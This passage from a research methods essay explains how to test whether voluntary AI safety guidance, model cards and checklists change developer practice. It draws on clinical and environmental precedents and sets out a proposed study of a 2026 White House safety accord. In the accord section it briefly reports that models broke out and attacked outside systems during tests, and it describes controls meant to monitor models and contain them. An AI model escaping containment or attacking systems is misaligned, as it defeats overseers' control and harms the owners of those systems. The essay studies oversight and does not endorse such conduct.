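| Conditions in which the animals lived | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether animals were assigned to groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Whether results were assessed blind | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Which animals or data were excluded | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| How the number of animals was chosen | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Median share of relevant items | 36.8% | 39.5% |

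Of the 38 items Hair and colleagues tested, only the one on the animals' living conditions improved significantly after they corrected for multiple comparisons. It covers details such as food, temperature and hours of light, which authors usually know and can add in a sentence. An author who never calculated how many animals the experiment needed can't honestly add that calculation afterward. Similarly, a developer writing a model card just before release can't honestly report work that was never done.

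In the checklist group, 301 of 332 accepted manuscripts (91%) came with a completed checklist, but the typical manuscript in that group still reported less than 40% of the relevant information. A survey that counted checklists would have measured only this compliance on paper and made the policy look successful.

The request may still have had other effects. In the published results, the checklist group did better on 29 of the 38 items, worse on six and the same on three, with an average improvement of about 2.4 percentage points. The researchers had designed the trial to detect much larger changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on a single item. The 12-point improvement in reporting random assignment is also promising, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 20 points, but they had not planned that comparison in advance. The request also delayed manuscripts, raising the median time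 before the journal assigned an editor from nine days to 13.

The trial also illustrates two rules for analyzing experiments. The first is to compare the groups as assigned, even if some people ignored the treatment. Excluding the 31 manuscripts without a checklist could have favored the checklist group by removing its least cooperative authors, although doing so hardly changed the results. The second is to check who dropped out after assignment. Hair and colleagues could score only accepted manuscripts, so if the checklist request had driven away careless authors, reporting would have looked better without any manuscript improving. This is less of a concern because acceptance rates were similar, at 54.7% in the control group and 51.3% in the checklist group.

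Checking the answers might have made the policy more effective. Hair and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reporting improves when someone assesses compliance during peer review. For AI documentation, a useful trial would compare a required template, the same template with a reviewer who checks the answers, and no template.

### What a laboratory leaves out

Berman and colleagues distinguish efficacy (whether a tool can work under ideal conditions) from effectiveness (whether it makes a difference in actual use). The experiments by McNamara and colleagues, Boyd, and Bhat and colleagues are closer to tests of efficacy, because participants had less than an hour of work and nobody depended on the result. In a company, an engineer who finds a problem may have to persuade a manager to miss a deadline, and may not succeed.

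Laboratory studies tend to replace teamwork with a task that one person does alone. In one evaluation that Berman and colleagues describe, the researchers told participants that they made decisions for their team and gave them a colleague's analysis to read. Participants could not ask the colleague about it or discuss it with anyone who disagreed. An experiment like this may show that a person understands a fairness report, but it does not show that a team would act on it.

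Experimental conditions could make guidance look more effective than it is. Nearly all of Boyd's participants opened the datasheet, but they had agreed to spend an hour on the task for a $40 gift card and knew that she was recording them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* is an observational study of an organization where one developer said she would use the responsible AI templates only if she had to. A data scientist there skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template, and another team filled in its templates afterward to show clients that it had complied.

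Laboratory experiments can also underestimate the effect of guidance. Working under a code of ethics for years may influence developers more than reading one for a few minutes, and a checklist may matter most when an employee can cite it in a dispute with a manager. A short solo task cannot capture either effect, so neither a null nor a positive laboratory result settles whether guidance works in practice.

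Hypothetical questions add the problem that people may not do what they say they would. McNamara and colleagues chose them partly because the software engineering researchers they interviewed in a pilot were reluctant to discuss their own ethical decisions. Almost a third of participants said they would write the test-evading software, so they were at least willing to give unflattering answers, but those who refused faced no consequences from a real employer.

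Recent guidance has not necessarily had stronger tests. *What Should I Do?* (2026) presents guidelines for using AI in software engineering and reports how 258 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and the drug company Pfizer rated each one on clarity, relevance and whether they wanted to adopt it. The researchers waited a year after developing the guidelines before collecting the ratings, to see whether the advice would still apply after rapid changes in AI tools. The ratings can help improve the wording and show which advice seems dated, but a developer who wants to adopt a guideline may never do so. No randomized trial of a published AI safety framework on real model releases appears to exist as of December 2026.

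### Field trials that researchers could run

A model-hosting site is probably the easiest place for a large trial. Hugging Face does not check the content or structure of a model card before publishing it, as Bhat and colleagues note, so it could add a prompt to the upload page. One group of accounts would see the current page, another would get an empty "Limitations" heading, and a third would have to answer the question "Under what conditions does this model fail, and how do you know?" The site should randomize accounts instead of individual models, because a developer who sees the question once may remember it for the next upload.

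The trial would need many accounts, but the site has them. If 17% of developers would describe a model's limitations anyway, detecting a rise to 20% with 80% power takes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.03² ≈ 2,600

accounts in each group. Counting only developers who finish their upload would be a mistake, because the prompt might make some give up. The main analysis should include every account in its original group and also report how many published a model.

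People who don't know which group a card came from could score a random sample for specific failures and test results, then repeat some of the tests to check the results. Counting filled-in sections would tell researchers little, because language models can now write them. To find out whether practice changed, researchers could look in the repository's history for new evaluation files or a corrected version of the model, and ask a random sample of developers in every group for dated test records. They could also remove the prompt after six months for half of the accounts that had it, to see whether developers keep testing without a reminder.

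Such a trial works best if developers don't know about it, which raises an ethical question. Hair and colleagues asked the ethics committee of the medical journal *BMJ* whether it was ethical to randomize manuscripts without telling authors, editors or reviewers while the trial was in progress, and most of its members thought it was. A prompt on an upload page carries similarly little risk, although a site's users might object if they learned about the trial later. The site could reduce that problem by stating in its terms that it tests different versions of its pages, and by publishing the results.

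A company could give its teams a new testing procedure in random order, a few teams each month. Managers may find this easier to accept than withholding the procedure from half the teams, because every team eventually gets it. Researchers would compare teams that already have the procedure with teams still waiting, using dated test plans, the number of risks tested and whether any release changed as a result. The managers who approve releases should also take part, because the trial also measures whether they act on test results.

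Researchers who score companies could also randomize which information they request. For the transparency index, they could ask each company for information on a random half of the 100 indicators and score the other half from whatever the company publishes anyway. Comparing the two halves would show how much companies disclose because someone asked. The comparison would probably understate the effect somewhat, because a company that looks up one fact for the researchers may publish related ones at the same time.

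Experiments are much less suitable for commitments that governments negotiate with the largest AI companies. Only 16 companies signed the White House commitments. Even if a government had been willing to choose the signatories at random, comparing two groups of eight could reliably detect only effects of about 1.4 standard deviations or larger. The companies left out could also have read the published text and followed it anyway.

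## Using comparison groups and timing to estimate an effect

In an experiment, researchers randomly choose which developers get the guidance. But companies decide whether and when to sign a commitment to a government, and those that sign may have behaved differently even before signing. This is a selection effect, a difference between adopters and non-adopters that existed before adoption but that people mistake for its result.

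The White House scores can be compared by Frontier Model Forum membership or by signing date, but the two comparisons are almost the same because the Forum's six members are also six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023. Forum members averaged 74.4%, against about 40% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues found that the July signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight companies that signed in September. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, which is below the September average.

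Neither gap is evidence that signing or joining changed what a company did. All 16 companies had signed, so there is no unsigned company to compare them with, and nobody scored them before they signed. The July group had two extra months to prepare, but this probably made little difference, since even the September group had more than 15 months before the scoring. Joining the Forum may have helped somewhat, because the Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep such commitments. But leading developers founded the Forum, and a single set of scores can't separate its influence from the practices they already had.

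With *Y*₁ for what a developer does and *Y*₀ for what it would have done without the guidance, a comparison of adopters with non-adopters gives

observed gap = average effect on adopters + (average *Y*₀ of adopters − average *Y*₀ of non-adopters).

The part in parentheses is the selection effect. Suppose only A and C of the first section's four invented developers had adopted the guidance. They would test nine and six risk areas, an average of 7.5, while B and D would test two and six, an average of 4, which leaves a gap of 3.5. The guidance added no areas for A and five for C, so its average effect on them is 2.5. The remaining 1.0 is the selection effect, because A and C would have averaged five areas without the guidance, compared with four for B and D.

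Researchers can reduce the selection effect by comparing companies of similar size and business, but only for differences they can measure. A chief executive's concern for safety, for example, affects both signing and testing, but no public database records it. The direction of the bias isn't always obvious, because companies may sign when they have a good record and wouldn't have to change anything, or when they have a bad record and need good publicity.

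### Comparing the same developers before and after

A before-and-after comparison measures each company against its own past, so differences between companies do not distort the estimate. But the estimate also includes the effects of everything else that changed over the same period. For the White House commitments, those changes include the release of ChatGPT less than eight months earlier.

Chance can also produce an apparent improvement. If a government writes guidance for the companies that had the worst incidents last year, some of them will do better next year because last year they were unlucky. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

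An interrupted time series deals with one of these problems, the trend that was already under way. The researcher measures the outcome many times before and after the guidance appears, fits a line to the earlier measurements and checks whether the later ones depart from it. The usual model is

*Y*ₜ = *a* + *bt* + *cD*ₜ + *dD*ₜ(*t* − *T*) + *e*ₜ.

Here *t* is time, *T* is the date of the guidance, and *D*ₜ is 0 before that date and 1 afterward. The trend before the guidance is *b*, the immediate jump is *c*, the change in trend is *d*, and *e*ₜ is noise.

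A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the outcome was already changing. Liang and colleagues found that the share of Hugging Face model cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.28 percentage points a week in 2022. If the site had added a reminder about limitations that immediately raised the share by four points, comparing the 20 weeks before the reminder with the 20 weeks after it would still show a fall of 1.6 points, because the old trend would have lowered the average by 5.6 points. An interrupted time series would find the four-point rise, provided that the trend would otherwise have continued in a straight line.

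That condition is hard to check, and the method can't separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of another event at about the same time. The estimate will also be wrong if developers act early. Companies that help negotiate a commitment know its contents months in advance, so some of the effect may come before the official date and look like part of the old trend. The method suits a site with thousands of uploads a week much better than a company with two major releases a year, which would provide only six measurements in three years.

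### Subtracting the change in a comparison group

Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group to estimate what would have changed anyway:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before).

The figures in this example are invented.

| Average number of risk areas tested | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Non-signatories | 3 | 5 | +2 |
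| Gap | 2 | 3 | +1 |

A before-and-after comparison of the signatories would give an estimated effect of three risk areas, and so would comparing them with non-signatories afterward. The first estimate includes two areas that non-signatories also gained, and the second includes a two-area lead that signatories already had at the start. Difference-in-differences removes these and gives an estimate of one risk area.

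The estimate is correct only if the signatories would also have added two areas without the commitment. This is the parallel-trends assumption. The groups can start at different levels, as long as they would have changed by the same amount without the commitment. A company that signs because it has just hired a large safety team violates the assumption, since its testing would have grown faster anyway.

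Nobody can verify parallel trends directly, because the assumption concerns what the signatories would have done if they had not signed. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. They can also repeat the calculation with a false date, such as a year before the commitment. If the false date gives an estimate as large as the real date does, something other than the commitment is probably responsible.

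The result can depend on the scale used to measure change. In the example, signatories increased their testing by 60% and non-signatories by 67%. A researcher who assumed that testing would have grown by the same percentage in both groups without the commitment would conclude that the commitment slightly reduced testing. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results and explain their choice. Scores with a maximum cause a similar problem, because a company that starts at 90% has little room to improve.

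The comparison group also has to be unaffected by the guidance, so it can't include competitors that copy the signatories.

### Adding model cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues used difference-in-differences to test whether a detailed model card leads more people to download a model. They chose 42 models from 2021 or 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a card for each model, which took about 40 minutes per model. The cards averaged almost 600 words.

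The employee uploaded 26 cards in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, the researchers drew 92 models at random from those that met the same conditions. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads, dividing each model's downloads by its earlier average so that the most popular models wouldn't dominate. Then they estimated

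*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁(new card) + *β*₂(after) + *β*₃(new card × after).

Each label in parentheses equals 1 when it applies and 0 when it doesn't. *β*₁ is the difference between the groups at the start, and *β*₂ is the change in the comparison group. *β*₃ is the difference-in-differences estimate, the extra change in the models with new cards.

The two batches gave very different results. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison group, an estimated effect of about −0.2 percentage points. In the second, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly for the comparison group.

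Thanksgiving could have hidden an effect in the first batch, as Liang and colleagues suggest, only if it made people pay less attention to the cards themselves in that batch and not in the second. The holiday fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and a general drop in downloads would also have affected the comparison group, whose downloads rose slightly. Luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the batches, so something else probably affected one of them. The second batch had 16 models, so one model whose downloads doubled would add six points to the average.

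The researchers call for larger randomized studies. Including more models would make the estimate less sensitive to a few unusual ones, and random assignment would remove the need to assume parallel trends. Six weeks of data is too little to show whether the groups had been moving together before the cards appeared.

Even a clear result would have described only users' behavior. The developers of the 42 models did not write the cards, so the study can't show that documentation guidance changes developers' work. The same design could address that question by measuring whether the developers who received a free card later kept it up to date, or wrote better cards for their other models.

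### Naming companies in an audit

The follow-up to the Gender Shades study comes closer because it measured what companies changed in their products. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products that guess a person's gender from a photo, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them two months later, naming the companies.

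Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. All three original companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The error rate for the same group was 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos.

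The table gives the error rates for all faces. The 2018 figures for the three named companies are calculated from the reported reductions.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error in May 2017 | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |

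Difference-in-differences needs each group's average before and after the audit, but this study has no 2017 average for the comparison group. The named companies' average error fell from 9.4% in 2017 to 2.2% in 2018, a drop of 7.2 points. The other two companies averaged 7.6% in 2018. If they had also averaged 7.6% in 2017, the estimated effect of the audit would be 7.2 points. If they had averaged 11%, it would be about 3.8 points. If they had averaged nearly 15%, it would be zero, because they would have improved just as much without appearing in the audit.

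The last possibility seems unlikely, since 15% is higher than the 2017 error of any company in the first audit. It is therefore reasonable to think the audit had some effect, though its size is unknown. The timing also fits, since all three companies released improvements within months of receiving the results, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they did.

There are still reasons for caution. Buolamwini and Raji chose the two extra companies after the first audit. They included Kairos because it had commented publicly on the findings, so it was not a company that the audit had left untouched, and Amazon because of news that police were using its software. Five companies are also very few. Even with a 2017 test of all five, the three named companies would show the three largest improvements one time in ten if naming made no difference:

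(3 × 2 × 1) / (5 × 4 × 3) = 1/10.

The companies may also have improved more on this set of photos than on others. The researchers had not shared the photos, but they had published enough information for a company to reconstruct the set.

The treatment was mainly public naming. The audit published each company's error rates next to its competitors', and newspapers reported them. Voluntary guidance usually doesn't compare companies publicly, and newspapers rarely report that a company has ignored a template. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of publishing test results than of publishing advice, although guidance could include a public test.

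### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

Researchers have used these designs most thoroughly on voluntary environmental programs, because US law makes the data available. Since 1987, manufacturing plants above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes them in the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants must report whether or not their company has joined a voluntary program, so researchers can compare the reported releases of members and non-members before and after the members joined.

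Responsible Care is the program that most resembles voluntary AI guidance. The US chemical industry's trade association created it in 1989, when public trust was low after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The program has ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. In its early years, members set their own targets and graded their own progress. The codes specified practices, such as running a waste reduction program, but not how much waste to cut. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

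King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated each plant's expected releases based on its size and branch of the industry.

They first looked at which companies joined Responsible Care. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known ones. This is the opposite of the selection that Wang and colleagues suspect in the White House commitments. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore make Responsible Care appear to increase pollution, even if it had no effect.

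Over the whole period, the industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly 50%. A before-and-after comparison could have credited Responsible Care with much of this fall. But the releases of non-members fell too, and King and Lenox compared how the yearly rate of improvement changed in each group. Before 1990, the two groups were improving at about the same rate, which gives some support to the parallel-trends assumption, although three years is a short baseline. From 1990 on, non-members improved 10.8 percentage points a year faster than before, and members only 1.7 points faster. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore

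1.7 − 10.8 = −9.1 percentage points a year,

with a 95% confidence interval from about −16.5 to −1.7. The estimate was similar when they analyzed plants instead of companies, and when they allowed for permanent differences between companies.

The result is good evidence against the claim that Responsible Care made members improve faster than other companies in those years. It is weaker evidence that the program made them worse. King and Lenox mention that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, for example by drawing critics' attention to companies outside the program. In that case, the program also affected the comparison group, and it could have reduced the industry's pollution while appearing to fail. Members may also have reported their early releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. Another result, limited to 1990–1996, was no longer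 statistically significant when the researchers compared each company only with itself. Most members had joined by 1990, so only the few that joined or left later could contribute to that comparison.

The program became stricter in 2005, when the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared member and non-member plants from 1995 to 2010. In its preliminary results, releases fell in both groups, and certification had no statistically significant effect on the difference between them. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not whether it reached a particular level of pollution. Audits of AI safety frameworks could have the same limit.

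To deal with selection, Vidovic and colleagues also used an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by affecting whether a company joins. They predicted a company's membership from characteristics of its other plants, then estimated the effect of membership on the plant in question. This can remove selection effects that difference-in-differences leaves behind, but only if the characteristics of the other plants have no separate connection with this plant's pollution. That is debatable when the same managers run all the plants.

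Other evidence is more favorable. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that later research with colleagues found that Responsible Care participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. Vidovic and colleagues also cite two studies in which plants externally certified to ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, reduced pollution more than uncertified plants. The findings about Responsible Care in the 1990s may therefore not apply to every voluntary program, or even to later versions of Responsible Care.

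### The dispute over the 33/50 program

Researchers can also disagree about a single program while using the same public data. In 1991, the EPA invited companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out, and the main reward for taking part was public recognition. About 1,300 joined. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

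The 1988 baseline alone makes this success hard to interpret, because any reductions between 1988 and 1991 came before the program existed. The first public release of the emissions data had embarrassed some companies into cutting pollution, and stricter federal limits on hazardous air pollutants were on the way. A company already reducing its releases could join and receive credit for cuts it had already planned.

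Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and corrected for the fact that participants had chosen to join. Corrections of this kind model the decision to join, then use that model to adjust the comparison of releases. Khanna and Damon concluded that participants had reduced their releases more than they would have without the program. Companies had joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid the costs of future liability and regulation.

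Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, came to the opposite conclusion using data on companies from 19 industry groups. They found that the program may have attracted some of the most polluting companies, but that the fall in releases between 1991 and 1995 came from a trend independent of the program. Participants' releases fell in both studies, but the studies differ in their estimates of what those releases would have been without the program (*Y*₀).

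Data on individual plants did not resolve the question. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011), Vidovic and Khanna analyzed 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies. Only some of the plants had made their own commitment to the EPA. Plants that released more were more likely to commit, but committing was not associated with a decline in releases of the 17 chemicals.

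In *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), Bi and Khanna also used data on which plants took part and found that participants' releases fell significantly faster. The effect was weaker when they counted participation by company instead of by plant.

One likely reason for the different results is the comparison group. Bi and Khanna included plants whose parent companies had never joined the program, while Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 study compared only plants whose parents had joined. If a chief executive joined and then told every plant to cut its releases, plants with and without their own commitment would improve together, and the 2011 comparison would show no effect. That study therefore measured only whether a plant's own commitment added anything to its parent's.

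The estimated effect also depends on how a study defines a participant. The EPA counted a whole company as taking part even if only one of its plants did. Treating all of the company's plants as participants mixes those that changed with those that didn't, which usually makes the estimated effect smaller. A study of AI guidance would face the same choice if one product team at a company used a template and the others ignored it.

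The sample may also matter. A program could work in the chemical industry, where companies are under close public scrutiny, but have little effect across 19 industry groups. Vidovic and Khanna say it is an open question whether participating companies reduced their releases more than others.

Reviews of several programs have been fairly discouraging. When Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine studies from 1999 to 2007 that measured performance objectively, the results were disappointing, according to *Study* (2008) in the trade magazine Environmental Protection. Darnall attributes the results partly to the programs' weak goals, and suggests that some companies outside the programs may have set themselves stronger ones.

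### Early and late joiners

A single average can hide large differences between companies that join a program at different times. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) studied Climate Challenge, a program in which US electric utilities made voluntary agreements with the government to limit greenhouse gases. They found that early joiners were more likely to cooperate substantively, while late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically. They attribute this to the different pressures on the two groups.

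This makes the White House scores harder to interpret. The July signatories may have scored higher because early joiners tried harder to keep their promises, which would be a change in behavior, or because they already did most of what the commitments asked, which would be a selection effect.

Companies that will sign later can serve as a comparison for companies that have just signed, because both were eventually willing to join. But if late joiners tend to be less serious, the two groups' practices may have been changing differently even before either signed. The comparison also has to end when the later group signs or starts preparing to sign.

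Using early joiners as the comparison for late joiners is even riskier. Suppose guidance increases the number of risk areas a company tests by two each year for several years after it signs. In the late group's first year, both groups add two areas, because the guidance is still affecting the early group. Difference-in-differences then gives an estimated effect of zero, even though the guidance caused both increases. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each new group of joiners only with companies that have not yet signed.

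Late joiners can also determine a result without anyone noticing. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the result depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. If late joiners to Responsible Care resembled late joiners to Climate Challenge, that comparison would miss any improvement among the founders.

### Finding comparisons among AI developers

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was still little evidence on how well voluntary or mandatory AI policies work, because many were so recent. The environmental studies suggest that better data may be as important as more time. King and Lenox had ten years of figures for members and non-members because the law required companies to report them, and they noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Voluntary disclosures are a poor substitute for legally required figures.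 Vidovic and Khanna cite research that found a strategic bias in companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions, which may have been no more than greenwashing.

AI has no equivalent record of how every developer tests its models. Hugging Face comes closest for documentation, because its public repositories include change histories for both developers who follow a template and those who don't. To track conduct, researchers can create their own record by testing products regularly. They need to include companies that aren't expected to sign a commitment, and to start before the next commitment appears. Otherwise they will be missing the same measurement as the Gender Shades follow-up.

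The dates when companies joined the Frontier Model Forum could also be useful. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Researchers could score archived documents from before and after May 2024 for Amazon, Meta and several companies that never joined, though they would have to leave out the indicators that give points for membership itself. Two companies are too few for a confident estimate, but if their scores rose no faster than the others', it would be harder to argue that joining explains the Forum members' lead.

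When every major company has signed a commitment, researchers can compare practices within each company. The White House commitment on watermarking covers audio and images but not text. A researcher could measure how often each company marked its images and its text before and after signing, then subtract the change for text from the change for images. This removes the effect of anything that influences both equally, such as a larger safety budget or a new chief executive. But text is harder to mark reliably, so progress on images might have been faster even without the commitment. A better comparison would use two practices that are about equally difficult, only one of which the guidance covers.

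## Putting a full study together

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary safety commitment at the White House. The commitment is a good subject for a study because two other large developers attended the meeting without signing, so they can serve as a comparison group, and because the first deadlines fall on December 31. A researcher who starts in early December can still record what all eight companies were doing before the deadlines. The Gender Shades follow-up lacked this baseline for its comparison group.

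### What the companies signed

The first step is to read the text that President Trump posted on Truth Social, because press accounts of it differ. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Searches for companies' statements about it should use both names. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. On the same day, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the older term with it.

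A small error in a press account could ruin an indicator. Duball quotes a promise that models will not hack or access technical systems "in intended ways", whereas AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) has "unintended".

The accord is under 400 words long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish for their most advanced models:

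- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

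The text, which Trump called "morally binding", contained no deadlines or penalties. The deadlines came from a December 3 meeting between the six companies and the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. Because of the words "aim to hold", a company that tries and fails to hold the meeting has arguably still met that commitment. The companies have no deadline for completing the audits.

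### Recording the starting point

The companies had little time to prepare for the accord. According to Stan, the idea came from a conversation at a state dinner the week before they signed it. A record from mid-September therefore shows what the companies were doing before they knew about the accord.

By mid-September, however, several companies were already responding to the breakouts of July, when their models had attacked outside systems during tests. A researcher could score archived documents and dated records from December 2025, June 2026 and mid-September 2026. If a company's containment of its models improved sharply between June and September, the accord can't be the reason, and some of the improvement after September may come from the same work.

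Some of the promised actions were not new. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI says frontier developers already work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, on evaluations before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements from May that allow such evaluations. A company could perhaps meet the December deadline by naming an evaluator it already worked with, without changing anything.

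The baseline should therefore include how much time and access each outside evaluator had, as well as whether there was one. Suppose an evaluator gets one week with a finished model in June 2026, and three weeks with the model and its training logs in 2027. The answer to "Does the company have an outside evaluator?" is yes both times, even though the company has changed its practice. The baseline should also include the date of the contract, because a company may hire an auditor in August and not announce it until December.

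Companies that write their own promises can choose steps they were going to take anyway. Stan relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped shape it. To check whether the promised steps were already planned, a researcher could ask Meta and Nvidia for budgets, job advertisements and plans from before the state dinner.

### Choosing comparison companies

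Microsoft and Amazon are the most obvious comparison companies. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed. Both build their own models, belong to the Frontier Model Forum and operate under the same American laws as the signatories. The researcher should still ask why they didn't sign, since a company that refused because it disliked outside audits would probably have changed differently from the signatories even if no one had signed.

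Two companies are too few for a useful statistical test. Adding Cohere, from Canada, and Mistral, from France, would bring the group to four. They are much smaller than most of the signatories and face less pressure from the US government, so they are worse guides to what Google or Meta would have done without the accord. But they are also less likely to copy the signatories. Given this tradeoff, the researcher can report the results with and without them.

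The researcher also has to define each company. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and the study should score only the AI business. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so its model releases may not be comparable with OpenAI's. The researcher should decide whether to include Nvidia before seeing any scores.

### Pairing documents with conduct

Each promise needs one indicator for what the company publishes and another for what it does.

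| Promise | Deadline | Document indicator | Conduct indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Dec. 31, 2026 | The company names the team and its leader | The team found a faulty control and the company fixed it |
| External auditor | Dec. 31, 2026 | The company names the auditor | The auditor had access to the model and test logs before release |
| Roadmap for controls | Dec. 31, 2026 | The company publishes a roadmap with dates | The controls worked by those dates |
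| Minimum standards | Jan. 31, 2027 | The company publishes a control policy | The company delayed or changed a release that fell short |
| Board committee review | Jan. 31, 2027 (aim) | The company announces the meeting | The committee saw the audit findings and had the faults fixed |
| No unintended hacking | None | The company publishes containment rules | Outside testers find no way out of the test environment |

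Because both indicators in a pair concern the same promise, a gap between them is easy to interpret. If the document indicators covered auditors and the conduct indicators covered watermarks, a gap might mean only that watermarks are harder to implement.

The indicator for delayed releases needs an extra rule, because a company whose models all meet its standards has nothing to delay. The researcher could list every release, identify those that failed a control when the company first tested them, and count how many of these it delayed, changed or canceled. If two releases failed and the company delayed one, it scores 50%. If none failed, the indicator does not apply, but the researcher should check whether the standards are so lenient that no model could fail them.

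Companies also delay releases for other reasons. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. A delay counts as evidence for the accord only if a record dated before the company postponed the release shows a failed control.

Outside researchers will not be able to score every conduct indicator. They can ask the auditor and the company separately about access and compare the answers. Securities filings may also help, because a misleading statement to investors carries legal risks that one in a blog post usually doesn't. If a company refuses to answer, researchers can record the score as unknown and calculate the results twice, once counting every unknown as a no and once as a yes.

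### Looking for what paperwork leaves out

A company that wants only the reputation for safety will tend to choose the easiest action that earns it, such as naming an auditor. Delaying a major release or letting outsiders examine an unreleased model is much harder, so these actions are better evidence that the company takes the controls seriously. Even a difficult action may not be useful, however, since a company can spend a great deal on an audit that examines the wrong risks.

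Work done only for show also tends to come too late to affect a decision. For each release, the researcher can record when the approver received the audit results and when they approved the release. The share of releases for which the results arrived before approval is a simple conduct score.

Secret questions can test conduct as well as disclosure. If the public rubric covers auditors' access to released models, a secret question might cover their access to models the company uses only internally. To prove that nobody changed the secret questions before the end of scoring, the researcher can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Editing the questions would produce a different code.

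Competition is the hardest test, because a company may follow its controls while it leads the market and drop them when a rival overtakes it. The researcher can define in advance what counts as being overtaken, for example a competitor's release that beats the company's best model on a named benchmark. The researcher can then compare the number of testing days and the auditor's access before and after. Internal messages are especially valuable for this. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing in the months before the attack on Hugging Face.

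### Fixing the rules before the deadline

The researcher should publish the indicators, scoring rules and comparison group with a dated registry before December 31. Otherwise, they would be tempted to drop an indicator that every company failed, or to accept a weak audit because most companies had one.

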